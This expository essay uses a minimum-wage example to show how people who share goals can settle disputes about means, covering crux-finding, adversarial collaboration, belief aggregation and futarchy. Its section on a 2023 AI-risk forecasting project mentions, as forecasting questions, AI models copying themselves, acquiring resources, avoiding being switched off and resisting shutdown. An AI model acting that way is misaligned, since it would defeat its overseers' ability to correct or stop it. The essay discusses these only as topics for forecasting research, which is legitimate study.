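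Now suppose the optimist does have a study that points to large losses. If he shows it, the minister's estimate will fall to 33% and the minister will drop the rise. The optimist's estimate has fallen only to 57%, so he still expects the rise to add about 104 dollars an hour to the workers' earnings. He is tempted to withhold the study because he wants what the minister wants.

If the minister knows that the optimist would hide bad news, silence lowers the minister's estimate to about 52%. That is still above 49%, so hiding bad news works. An optimist who has no study is suspected too, which gives him a reason to get one. Che and Kartik call this the motive to "avoid prejudice". They also describe a "persuasion" motive. The optimist thinks evidence will prove him right, so he expects that a study he had to publish would raise the minister's estimate from 60% to 65% on average.

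An adviser who disagrees more with the decision maker looks harder for evidence and reveals less of what he finds. Che and Kartik conclude that a decision maker with many advisers to choose from should pick one whose opinion differs somewhat from her own.

The temptation depends on being able to hide results. *Strategic Research Funding* (Escudé and Sinander, 2019) models a planner who pays for public research and can stop paying but cannot hide what has been found. If she and the public share preferences and differ only in their priors, and she is patient enough, she funds research until everyone has full information. An impatient planner may stop as soon as the public supports the policy she wants, because the next finding might change their minds. The optimist and the pessimist can remove both temptations by agreeing, before either has seen any results, to finish a study and publish it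 whatever the outcome.

### The crux procedure

A debate about means can follow four steps:

1. Each person states the end and answers conditional questions, to check that they share it.
2. They look for the crux, the claim that would change at least one person's position.
3. They agree what evidence would count, and how much, before anyone has seen it.
4. They run the test or, if they can't, make forecasts or bet.

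When the optimist and the pessimist state their shared end, they may find that they have been using words differently. The online essay *Four Types of Disagreement* separates disputes about labels from disputes about facts, values and strategy. In its example, two people who both want to protect animals argue over whether a plant-based meal from a fast-food chain is "vegan". The optimist and the pessimist could similarly argue over whether someone whose hours fall from 40 to 20 has "lost a job". Since both care about total earnings, they can drop the phrase and discuss earnings directly.

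If two people judge the rise by earnings alone and assume, as before, that nobody's hours change, the question they need to settle is still whether job losses exceed 9.1%.

Agreeing on evidence takes more work. Suppose the government can raise the wage in some towns, chosen by lot, and leave it at 10 dollars in others. The two agree to use payroll records, to compare the towns after a year, and to publish the result. They also agree that the trial is 90% reliable, meaning that it will show losses below 9.1% nine times in ten if the true figure is 3%, and above 9.1% nine times in ten if it is 15%. They can then work out in advance what each result should do to them:

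| | Before the trial | If losses are below 9.1% | If losses are above 9.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist's probability of small losses | 80% | 97% | 31% |
| Pessimist's probability of small losses | 20% | 69% | 3% |

Either result puts both of them on the same side of 49%. A weaker trial, with results only four times as likely under one hypothesis as under the other, would not guarantee this. A good result would still win over the pessimist, but a bad result would lower the optimist only to 50%, so he would keep supporting the rise. The pessimist would be right to refuse such a trial, because it could change only his position on the rise.

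Before the trial, the optimist should put the chance of a result below 9.1% at 74%, and the pessimist at 26%. If they bet 100 dollars each at even odds, both expect to gain 48 dollars on average, so neither can refuse on the ground that the bet is unfair. A refusal would suggest that one of them is less sure than he claims, or that he dislikes gambling. They can also make forecasts and score them by the square of the error. On that rule, someone who believes 74% and announces 100% expects a penalty of 0.26, compared with 0.19 for an honest answer. (Letting betting markets choose a whole country's policies raises further problems.)

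### What happens when opponents design the test together

Scientists call the third and fourth steps adversarial collaboration. Researchers who disagree design a study together and say in advance which results would count against their own views. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted the method as an alternative to publishing a critique, a reply and a rejoinder. McQueen and Müller (2026), in *Theoretical adversarial collaboration*, trace the first explicit case to 1988, when two teams worked together because their separate experiments on goal setting had produced very different results.

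Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, asked researchers who had tried adversarial collaboration whether it worked. They contacted 87 researchers from 18 projects, and 29, from 13 projects, replied. About 34% reported that somebody had changed their beliefs, 24% said that nobody had, and 41% said it was complicated. Most thought the research was better than their usual work, and nobody thought it was worse. All but two would do it again, though nine of those willing had reservations.

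Nobody, however, said that the results fitted the opponent's view better than their own, and five complained that the opponent had not moved far enough. If results often favoured one side, some of the 29 should have been on the losing side. Isch and colleagues say that the losers may not have replied, that they may not have noticed they had lost, or that clear victories may be rare. One of the neutral arbiters said both sides were usually "a bit right and a bit wrong in different contexts". The survey also overstates the method's success, because nobody who had abandoned a collaboration answered it.

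A collaboration on politics had a similar result. *An Adversarial Collaboration on the Rigidity-of-the-Right, Rigidity-of-Extremes, or Symmetry* (Bowes and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies with 6,181 Americans that tested whether conservatives, people at both extremes, or neither are worse at updating their beliefs on evidence. Its subtitle, "The Answer Depends on the Question", summarizes the result. Such a result can help a minister even though neither side wins. If the optimist is right about cities and the pessimist about small towns, the government can set a different wage for each.

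Agreeing on a test also has a drawback. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, a report from a collaboration between rival theories of consciousness, explains that looking for an experiment on which every theory makes a prediction can lead to compromises that test something peripheral. Some theories also need extra assumptions to predict anything, so their supporters have little confidence in those predictions and concede little when they fail. The optimist and the pessimist would also be testing something peripheral if they settled for a trial in one chain of cafés because both could predict its outcome, since they disagree about how factories and farms will respond.

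Many claims about policy cannot be tested by experiment, and McQueen and Müller offer a template for debating them. One person defends a theory or policy proposal and another criticises it. They first agree what would shift their views. Under the defender's supervision, the critic states the strongest version of the proposal. The critic then develops objections, which the defender checks for misunderstandings. The collaboration succeeds if the defender admits that the proposal needs revising, or if the critic admits that it survives, but only because of an argument that nobody had made before. McQueen and Müller used the template on each other's work, with Müller as the defender and McQueen as the critic in *Realism about the external world* (2026).

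The template should produce better arguments than a staged debate. But McQueen and Müller deliberately excluded "the proposal is false" from its possible outcomes, because they think it unrealistic to expect a theorist to give up a theory entirely. A minister who has to vote for or against the proposal would therefore learn the best case for it from such a collaboration, but not whether to accept it.

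### A trial of the procedure on AI risk

The most thorough attempt to find cruxes was a project on whether artificial intelligence will destroy humanity, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. The project brought together 22 people who disagreed about the chance of an "existential catastrophe" from AI by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The other eleven were worried, and most of them did research on AI safety or related questions. Their forecasts are out of date, since GPT-4 had only just appeared, but the project is still a test of the method, because the participants followed most of the procedure and presumably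 all wanted humanity to survive.

The participants had eight weeks to argue on an online forum and in video calls between pairs, one from each side, in which each person summarised the other's view. The median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median worried participant for 31. Participants and researchers looked for cruxes among events that would either happen or not by 2030, and came up with about 250 ideas. Participants made quick forecasts on 33 questions and studied four more closely. For each question, they estimated how likely the event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if the event happened.

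By the end, the median sceptic's forecast had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median worried participant's had fallen from 25% to 20%. The debate caused only part of this change. Of the six worried participants who lowered their forecasts, three said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take the risk seriously. In a final survey, each side described the other's best arguments much as the other side did, so misunderstanding was probably not the obstacle to agreement.

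*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier and larger tournament with the same result. Specialists and superforecasters had four months of discussion and incentives to share their best arguments, but neither group materially changed the other's views.

The best crux in the 2023 project was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by about 5%.

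Rosenberg and colleagues give a hypothetical example of a much better crux. Alice thinks there is a 1% chance of extinction from AI and Bob thinks there is a 40% chance. Both would say 90% if AI transforms the economy by 2030, and less than 1% if it doesn't. They disagree only about how likely that transformation is, which Alice puts at 1% and Bob at 44%, so by 2030 they will nearly agree. The optimist and the pessimist are in the same position, since a single fact about jobs divides them, but the sceptics and the worried participants were not.

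### Three ways for a crux to fail

Some disputes rest on many small cruxes. You can recognize these disputes because people keep conceding points, or say they would, but their overall views hardly change. For half of the worried participants, the most informative question gave at most about 5% of the information they would get from knowing the outcome. For half of the sceptics, it gave at most about 10%. Confident people will always expect their estimates to change little. Someone who gives a catastrophe a 0.1% chance cannot think she is more than 10% likely to raise her estimate to 1% later, because her current estimate would then already be higher.

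The remedy is to settle several questions together. Suppose each of five independent findings is one and a half times as likely if job losses are small as if they are large. One finding would raise the pessimist's probability that losses are small from 20% to only 27%, but all five would raise it to 65% and change his vote. The AI project could not measure this combined effect because the researchers did not ask participants what they would think if several events happened together.

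Bundling small cruxes helps less when they belong to different people. The worried participants cared most about research on making AI systems safe, and the sceptics about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power. Both groups thought there was a 5% chance that experts would agree by 2030 on a solution in principle to aligning AI with human aims. If that happened, the median worried participant would have lowered their forecast to 2%, and the median sceptic would not have changed theirs. Each group's most informative question for 2030 was whether people on its own side would change their minds. That may be sensible deference, but if everyone waits for their allies to change their minds first, nobody will do so until someone examines the evidence for themselves.

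A crux may also resolve too late to inform the decision. A sign of this is that the two sides agree about the distant future but disagree about when it will arrive. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30% to a broader set of disasters over the next thousand years, and the worried participants gave 40%. But the median worried participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. The evidence that would settle this will come long after governments must decide how to regulate AI. In the wage case, the pessimist might say that employers will take fifteen years to replace workers with machines, and no one-year trial could prove him wrong.

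Early results could help people decide whose long-range forecasts to trust, but the first attempt to use them this way gave no guidance. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 of the 2022 tournament's 172 questions whose answers are now known. Both groups underestimated AI. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and specialists 8.6%, to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached that level in July 2025. The specialists did better on AI, but the two groups were about equally accurate overall, and accuracy was unrelated to how much risk people saw by 2100. More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, as do most of the cruxes from 2023.

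Finally, people may change their crux after it has been tested. The trial shows losses of 4%, and the pessimist objects that the towns were unusually prosperous that year. He may be right, but he wrote beforehand that such a result would move him to 69%, so if he is still at 25% he should explain why to the optimist. Without that written figure, the optimist could not tell that anything had changed. A fair rule is to accept a new objection if it comes with a new prediction that could fail, such as that losses will exceed 9.1% in poorer towns. If that prediction also fails and the pessimist raises a third objection, job losses were probably never the crux.

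Sometimes a crux moves because the two sides had pictured different events. Rosenberg and colleagues consider the question of whether an AI will resist being shut down. A worried person may imagine a machine defying governments, while a sceptic imagines a harmless incident that fits the wording. Both forecasts are sincere, but they are about different things, so when something in between happens, both sides will say it proves little. To prevent this, the two sides should describe two or three borderline cases before the event and agree how to count them.

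### When to stop arguing about facts

Settling a factual disagreement can't affect a decision if no finding would change what anybody wants to do, and this can be true even when people still disagree widely about the facts. One of the AI sceptics wrote that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same policy response as a 25% chance, because both were far too high. For that person and a worried opponent who agreed, the probability they had spent eight weeks debating was not a crux for policy.

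A fact may matter and still not be worth waiting for. After a good result from the trial, the optimist is 97% sure that losses are small. He estimates that waiting another year for a perfect answer would cost the workers 634 dollars an hour during that year and save them about 18 dollars an hour in each later year, so waiting would be worthwhile only if the rise lasted more than 36 years. The pessimist, who is 69% sure that losses are small, estimates the cost at 264 dollars and the saving at 200, so by his figures waiting would recover its cost within two years. They now support the same policy but still disagree about whether to study it further. If the government can repeal the rise, they don't need to resolve this, because it can raise the wage now and check the payroll records while the rise is in effect.

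At other times people agree on the facts and still disagree about the policy. Suppose the two come to agree that 5% of the workers will lose their jobs, but the pessimist still opposes the rise because he counts a displaced worker's dollars double. More studies of job losses will not help, so they need to discuss that weight instead. The optimist can first ask whether it rests on a belief that evidence could correct. If it doesn't, he can ask whether the pessimist applies the same weight to policies he likes. They can also make the weight irrelevant by having the workers who gain compensate those who lose.

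Better evidence that a false forecast is effective will not sway a minister who would refuse to publish it even if it were sure to work. Her colleague can argue that the rule against lying has exceptions, or that the forecast is not really a lie. He will probably do better to ask which honest campaigns she would support, because they can still investigate the likely effects of those together.

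## How a group should decide when it shares ends but not beliefs

The optimist and the pessimist may debate in good faith, exchange all their evidence and still disagree on the day of the vote about how many jobs will be lost. A government can't leave the question open as two scholars could, because doing nothing keeps the wage at 10 dollars, which is the outcome the pessimist wants. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron treats this situation as the normal condition of politics, in which people feel the need for a common decision but disagree about what it should be (Latham-Gambi 2020, *Jeremy Waldron and the Circumstances of Politics*).

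### Averaging the forecasts

A group that shares its ends can average its members' forecasts and choose the policy that does best under the average forecast. If the optimist's 3% and the pessimist's 15% count equally, the expected job loss is 9%. That leaves 910 workers earning 11 dollars an hour, or 10,010 dollars an hour in total, so the rise barely passes.

This method never overrides a preference that every member holds. Let wᵢ be the weight on member i's forecast, with the weights adding up to 1. Then

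Σᵢ wᵢVᵢ(a) = Σₒ [Σᵢ wᵢPᵢ(o | a)] × U(o)

The left side is the average of the values the members assign to policy a. The right side is the value of a calculated from their averaged probabilities. The two are equal because every member has the same U. So if every member prefers one policy to another, that policy also has the higher value under the averaged probabilities.

This guarantee does not hold when a group's members also have different values. For example, two ministers might expect different job losses and also give different weights to the 10 dollars an hour that each displaced worker loses.

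| | Expected job losses | Weight on a displaced worker's dollar | Value of the rise per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| One minister | 8% | 1 | +120 |
| The other minister | 3% | 3 | +70 |
| Averages | 5.5% | 2 | −155 |

Both ministers want the rise, but a government that averaged their forecasts and their values separately would reject it. *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making* (Hylland and Zeckhauser, 1979) proves that the problem extends beyond averaging. Suppose a procedure derives the group's beliefs only from its members' beliefs and its values only from its members' values. If it also accepts any belief that all members hold, and never chooses a policy when everyone prefers another, it must let one person dictate the group's beliefs. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) finds a similar impossibility for people who do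 not follow the ordinary formula for expected value.

### Agreeing for opposite reasons

One solution is to deny that a group must always do what its members unanimously prefer. *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives the example of two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. Each values winning at 1, calling it off at 0 and dying at −5, so each will fight only if he thinks his chance of winning is above five in six, and they can't both be right. The average of their values for the duel is −2 whoever wins, so a group that went by the average would call off a fight that both men want, which seems correct here.

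Gilboa and colleagues therefore require the group to follow its members' shared judgement only when all of them agree how likely each result is. They prove that a group meets this condition exactly when its probabilities are a weighted sum of its members' probabilities and its values are a weighted sum of their values. If the members have the same values, such a group can still follow all their unanimous preferences, so the theorem supports averaging the members' probabilities in the wage case.

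The economist Philippe Mongin called agreements like the duellists' "spurious unanimity". In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015, written in 1997), he imagines a poor country deciding whether to accept a free bridge to a rich neighbour. Some citizens want the bridge because they expect foreign goods and customs to replace a way of life they consider backward. The rest want it because they expect too little traffic to disturb a way of life they love. Mongin argues that their unanimity gives an outside body no reason to build the bridge, because a bare preference is not a reason for anyone else to act and the citizens' reasons contradict each other. He adds that it gives no reason to refuse either.

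The wage rise could attract a coalition of this kind. The optimist backs it because he expects it to remove only 3% of the jobs. A reformer thinks the worst-paid jobs degrade the people who do them. He would back the rise only if it removed at least 10% of those jobs, and he expects it to remove 15%. They cannot both be right to back it, because any job losses low enough for the optimist would be too low for the reformer.

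People can agree on a voting rule in the same way. In an example from *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025), supporters and opponents of an amendment each believe that more than two thirds of voters are on their side. Both therefore welcome a rule that requires a two-thirds majority, though at least one side must be wrong about the voters.

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, views agreement without shared reasons more favorably. He calls an agreement "incompletely theorized" when people accept a particular outcome without agreeing on the principles behind it. For instance, people may agree to protect a rare species even though one values nature for its own sake, another wants stable ecosystems, and a third hopes for new medicines. Sunstein thinks such agreements let people with deep differences live together and respect one another.

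The cases differ in whether all the reasons could be true at once. A species can matter for its own sake and also yield a medicine, but the bridge cannot bring in both many foreign goods and very few. Allies can find out which kind of agreement they have by asking each other whether they would still want the policy if the other's forecast were right. The optimist and the reformer would both say no. They may still legitimately vote together, since a democracy doesn't require voters to share reasons, but the government should expect to lose the support of one of them once payroll records show whose forecast was right.

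### Who sets the weights

Gilboa and colleagues' theorem does not fix the weights, and even allows one person's forecast to get all the weight. In the wage case the weights decide the outcome, because the rise fails if the optimist's forecast gets less than about 49%. The group cannot simply give more weight to whoever is right about jobs, because its members disagree about who that is. Latham-Gambi reports that Waldron makes a similar objection to choosing a decision procedure for how well it reaches the right view of people's rights. Doing so, he says, would "reproduce not resolve" the problem.

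Past accuracy is a better guide. Suppose the optimist's earlier forecasts typically missed by 4 percentage points and the pessimist's by 8. If their errors are independent and unbiased, the best weights are inversely proportional to the squares of those typical errors, so the optimist's forecast gets 80% of the weight. The expected loss is then 5.4%, and the rise passes comfortably. But each minister will favour the scoring rule that suits him, so they should agree on one before anyone makes a forecast.

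Averaging also rewards exaggeration, even among people who share an end. Suppose the pessimist really expects losses of 12%. Averaged with the optimist's 3%, that gives 7.5%, and the rise passes. If he announces 20%, the average is 11.5% and the rise fails, the outcome he sincerely believes is better for the workers. A vote removes this incentive, because a minister above the break-even point gains nothing by moving further above it. But a vote ignores how far apart people are. If three ministers expect losses of 8%, 8% and 15%, the rise wins by two votes to one, although their average of 10.3% is above the break-even point.

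Before averaging its members' probabilities, a group should find out what each member knows. Suppose employers will respond to the rise in one of three ways: cutting jobs, cutting hours or raising prices. One adviser discovers that they won't cut jobs, and another that they won't cut hours. Each gives higher prices a probability of 50%, so the average is also 50%, although together they know enough to be certain that prices will rise. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) credits Mongin and Marcus Pivato with pointing out this problem, which they call complementary ignorance.

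The group can avoid this problem by multiplying the advisers' probabilities for each result, taking the square root of each product and rescaling the answers so that they add up to 1. Higher prices then get a probability of 100%. In *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, Dietrich (2021) shows that, under mild conditions, a group must combine beliefs in this geometric way if it also wants to learn from evidence by Bayes' rule.

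A plain average depends on whether the group averages before or after it updates on new evidence. The study moved the optimist from 80% to 94% and the pessimist from 20% to 50%, so the average of their updated figures is 72%. If the group instead averages first, at 50%, and then updates on the study, it reaches 80%. The geometric method gives 80% either way, but it doesn't correct bad judgement. If the advisers had ruled out job cuts and shorter hours from mere prejudice, multiplying their probabilities would still have made the remaining option certain.

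Members may also have only a range of probabilities to contribute, not an exact one. Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, describe two politicians who value a reform's possible results identically and would adopt it if its chance of success were at least 70%. Ann puts the chance between 60% and 80%, and Bob between 20% and 30%, so neither is ready to endorse the reform. A group that adopted Ann's highest figure would endorse it anyway. Kurata and Nakamura rule this out by requiring the group to keep at least one average of each pair of its members' probabilities, such as Ann's 60% and Bob's 30%. The group then has a range of probabilities, like its members, and endorses the reform only if every probability in that range is at least 70%.

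### Voters for ends, experts or markets for means

A whole country cannot average its citizens' forecasts of job losses, because most citizens have not made any. *Values Only Voting* (2017), a post on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, quotes the American philosopher Thomas Christiano, who writes that knowledge of means "requires an immense amount of social science" and concludes that citizens should do a job other than forecasting.

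Christiano (2019), in *Democracy, Participation, and Information*, proposes that citizens choose society's aims and the trade-offs between them, while the rest of the state works out how to achieve them. In the wage case, citizens would decide how much weight to give a displaced worker's dollar, and economists would estimate how many workers the rise would displace. Christiano defends this split on the grounds that any choice of experts on society's aims would be controversial, whereas people rely every day on experts in means, such as doctors and mechanics. He admits that the model is incomplete, because citizens also need reasonable confidence that the state is pursuing the aims they chose. That confidence takes some knowledge of means, which affluent and educated people have more of.

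*Christiano's Deliberative Expertism and Choice Architecture* (Ivanković 2015) sets out Christiano's answer, which relies on chains of overlapping understanding. For example, an economist explains a finding to a policy analyst, who explains it to a journalist, who explains it to readers. Ivanković worries about how citizens state their aims, because people often answer differently when the same choice is worded differently. They may accept a policy described as letting 970 of 1,000 workers keep their jobs, but reject the same policy described as putting 30 out of work. Whoever words the question can therefore influence the aims that citizens state.

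The split also moves the disagreement about means to the economists. They disagree about job losses too, so someone still has to combine their forecasts. Robin Hanson would leave that to a betting market. In *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (2007), he argues that democracies fail mainly because they use too little of the available information, and that speculative markets are the best institutions we know for gathering it.

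Hanson's *Futarchy* proposes that elected representatives define a measure of national welfare, which might include health, leisure and equality as well as income. Traders then bet on what the measure will be if a policy passes and what it will be if the policy fails. The policy becomes law if the market clearly estimates that it would raise the measure. After the decision, the market cancels the bets whose condition was not met and returns the money.

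Suppose the measure is the 1,000 workers' total earnings two years from now. If traders price earnings at 10,300 dollars an hour with the rise and 10,000 without it, the rise becomes law. Each person's influence depends on how much money they will risk. People who know little are likely to lose money and drop out. A restaurant chain could spend money to push the price down, but other traders would profit by pushing it back.

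Hanson reports that betting markets predicted American presidential elections more accurately than major polls in 451 of 596 comparisons. They also beat Hewlett-Packard's official forecasts of its printer sales six times out of eight. In both cases the result was soon known and nobody could dispute it. A market on the effects of a policy would have neither advantage, and half of its bets would never pay out.

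The blogger Dynomight raises a deeper objection in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*. These prices show what traders expect to find if the policy passes, which can differ from what the policy causes. In Dynomight's example, coin A lands heads 60% of the time, and coin B either always lands heads (a 59% chance) or always lands tails. Traders bet on whether each coin will land heads, and the organisers then flip whichever has the higher price and refund the bets on the other. Coin A is the better choice, but traders will pay more for B if they expect to learn which kind of coin it is before the market closes. If B turns out to be the tails coin, its price will fall and they will get their money back. Hanson quotes Dynomight's account of a real market like this, set up by Bolton Bailey, in which traders bid B far above A.

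Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, accepts that prices go wrong when new information can arrive between the trading and the decision, and wants governments to prevent this error. They can decide as soon as the market settles, let officials with inside knowledge trade, or make some decisions at random. Governments that don't know when they will decide can add "wait" as an option. Dynomight says that each of these remedies has drawbacks, and would treat the prices like observational statistics, as one piece of evidence among others. This leaves a narrower role for Hanson's plan, in decisions whose date the government can fix and whose results it can measure.

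### Values inside the forecasts

Both proposals assume that someone can estimate the effects of a policy without making value judgements. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists cannot avoid making them. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People rightly want more evidence that a drug is not toxic than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

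An economist who is 70% sure that job losses will be small makes a value judgement if she tells the minister they will be small without mentioning her uncertainty, because someone who counts displaced workers' dollars double would need to be more than 70% sure.

The standard reply, which Richard Jeffrey gave in 1956, is that scientists need not accept hypotheses at all. The economist can report 70% and let citizens decide whether it is enough. Rudner had foreseen this and answered that reporting 70% means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 70%. That is true, but it is a smaller problem, because reporting 70% when the right figure is 72% matters only if the citizens' threshold lies between the two. The economist can also say how far her figure might be out. Rudner's argument is weaker still among people who share an end and its weights, because they would all set the same threshold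 and the economist only has to know what it is.

In *The blurred line between facts and values*, the philosopher Fabienne Peter argues that value judgements enter factual claims through the conventions of research. Economic theories, for example, rest on assumptions about rational behaviour that reflect views about what rationality is. Much expert advice therefore contains values that nobody voted for, and readers have to learn to notice them. Anyone estimating job losses has to decide whether to count a student who gives up weekend work the same as a parent who is sacked, and the published percentage won't show which they chose.

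*Prediction Laundering* (2026), a study of the betting site Polymarket, argues that the site's prices turn contested, value-laden judgements into probabilities that look neutral. Readers see a percentage but not the disputes over how the site's rules settle a question.

Researchers can make these values visible by repeating an estimate under different conventions. If estimated job losses are 4% with the student counted and 3% without her, both are well below the break-even point of 9.1%, so the convention does not affect the vote. If the figures are 10% and 8%, the convention decides the vote, so citizens should choose it. According to Ivanković, Christiano relies on a related safeguard, a civil society diverse enough to have its own experts, so that no single group's assumptions go unchallenged. Peter's point makes the split between voters and experts less clear, but she gives no reason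 to think that most estimates would change enough to affect a vote.

### Trials and steps that can be undone

The optimist and the pessimist can sometimes avoid combining their forecasts. The one-year trial described earlier, in towns chosen by lot, gives the right answer nine times in ten. The table shows the average change in the workers' total earnings, in dollars an hour, that the optimist and the pessimist each expect from three plans, and the change implied by an equal average of their probabilities.

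| | Never raise the wage | Raise it now | Raise it after a year, if the trial succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist (80% chance of small losses) | 0 | 406 | 469 |
| Equal average (50%) | 0 | 10 | 269 |
| Pessimist (20%) | 0 | −386 | 69 |

The pessimist prefers the trial to his own first choice because it would reveal if he is wrong. The optimist loses a year of the rise, but the trial protects him against being wrong, and by his figures that protection outweighs the loss if the policy would last at least eight years. In that case, any average of their probabilities would also favour the trial, so they needn't argue about whose forecast should count for more. Although they expect opposite results, their agreement is not spurious unanimity, because they agree on what to do after either result.

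When a trial is impossible, a government can pass a law that expires after two years unless parliament renews it. This works only if the law's effects end when it does. A café that has bought ordering machines will not rehire its cashiers when the wage falls back to 10 dollars, and workers who have moved to more expensive flats will suffer from a pay cut. Before calling a step reversible, the two should list what ending the law would not undo.

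Smaller steps are easier to reverse, but their results may not show what a larger step would do. For a rise of 25 cents, the break-even share of job losses is 2.4%, and employers who would absorb that rise might still cut jobs if it were a dollar.

A government can also try several means at once, with a higher minimum wage in some regions and a wage subsidy in others. This limits the damage if one fails, and the government learns more than it would from a single policy. In O'Connor and Weatherall's model, a few stubborn believers could have saved the groups that gave up the better treatment too early, because they would have continued to produce evidence about it. A group may therefore do better if some members keep testing an idea that the group has rejected on average, as long as the tests are small.

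### When delay or division costs more than a wrong choice

Waiting lost little in the wage case because the averaged forecasts put the value of the rise close to zero and the wrong choice would have left workers worse off than doing nothing. Waiting can lose more when even the wrong choice is better than doing nothing. Suppose engineers disagree about which of two flood barriers to build. The right one would prevent 100 million dollars of damage and the wrong one 60 million, and the group thinks each is equally likely to be the right one. Building either now would prevent 80 million on average. A study that settled the question would raise that to 100 million, so it is worth waiting for only if the delay costs less than 20 million. In general, when two options are equally likely to be right, a group should give up at most half the difference in value between the right choice and the wrong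 one to learn for certain which is right.

A group can also do worse by dividing its resources among several means than by putting them all into the wrong one. Dividing them works when half the money does about half the good. But two half-built flood barriers stop no water, and a vaccination campaign that splits its budget between two vaccines may not give either one to enough people to halt an epidemic.

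Allies can split their votes as well as their money. In a parliament of 100, suppose 35 members want a minimum-wage rise, 25 want a wage subsidy for the same workers, and 40 want neither. If each faction votes only for its own bill, both bills fail, although 60 members want to help and may all think either policy better than nothing. The 60 would do better to toss a coin and all support the winning bill. Latham-Gambi grants that random selection need not be unfair but denies that it is collective action, so the 60 might prefer to vote among themselves. They would probably choose the wage rise, by 35 to 25.

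A member who thinks the wage rise would lower workers' earnings has no such reason to join in, because she expects it to be worse than doing nothing. Members who think the rise would help, but less than the subsidy, can support it and record their forecasts, so that the 60 can switch policies if the payroll figures match those forecasts.
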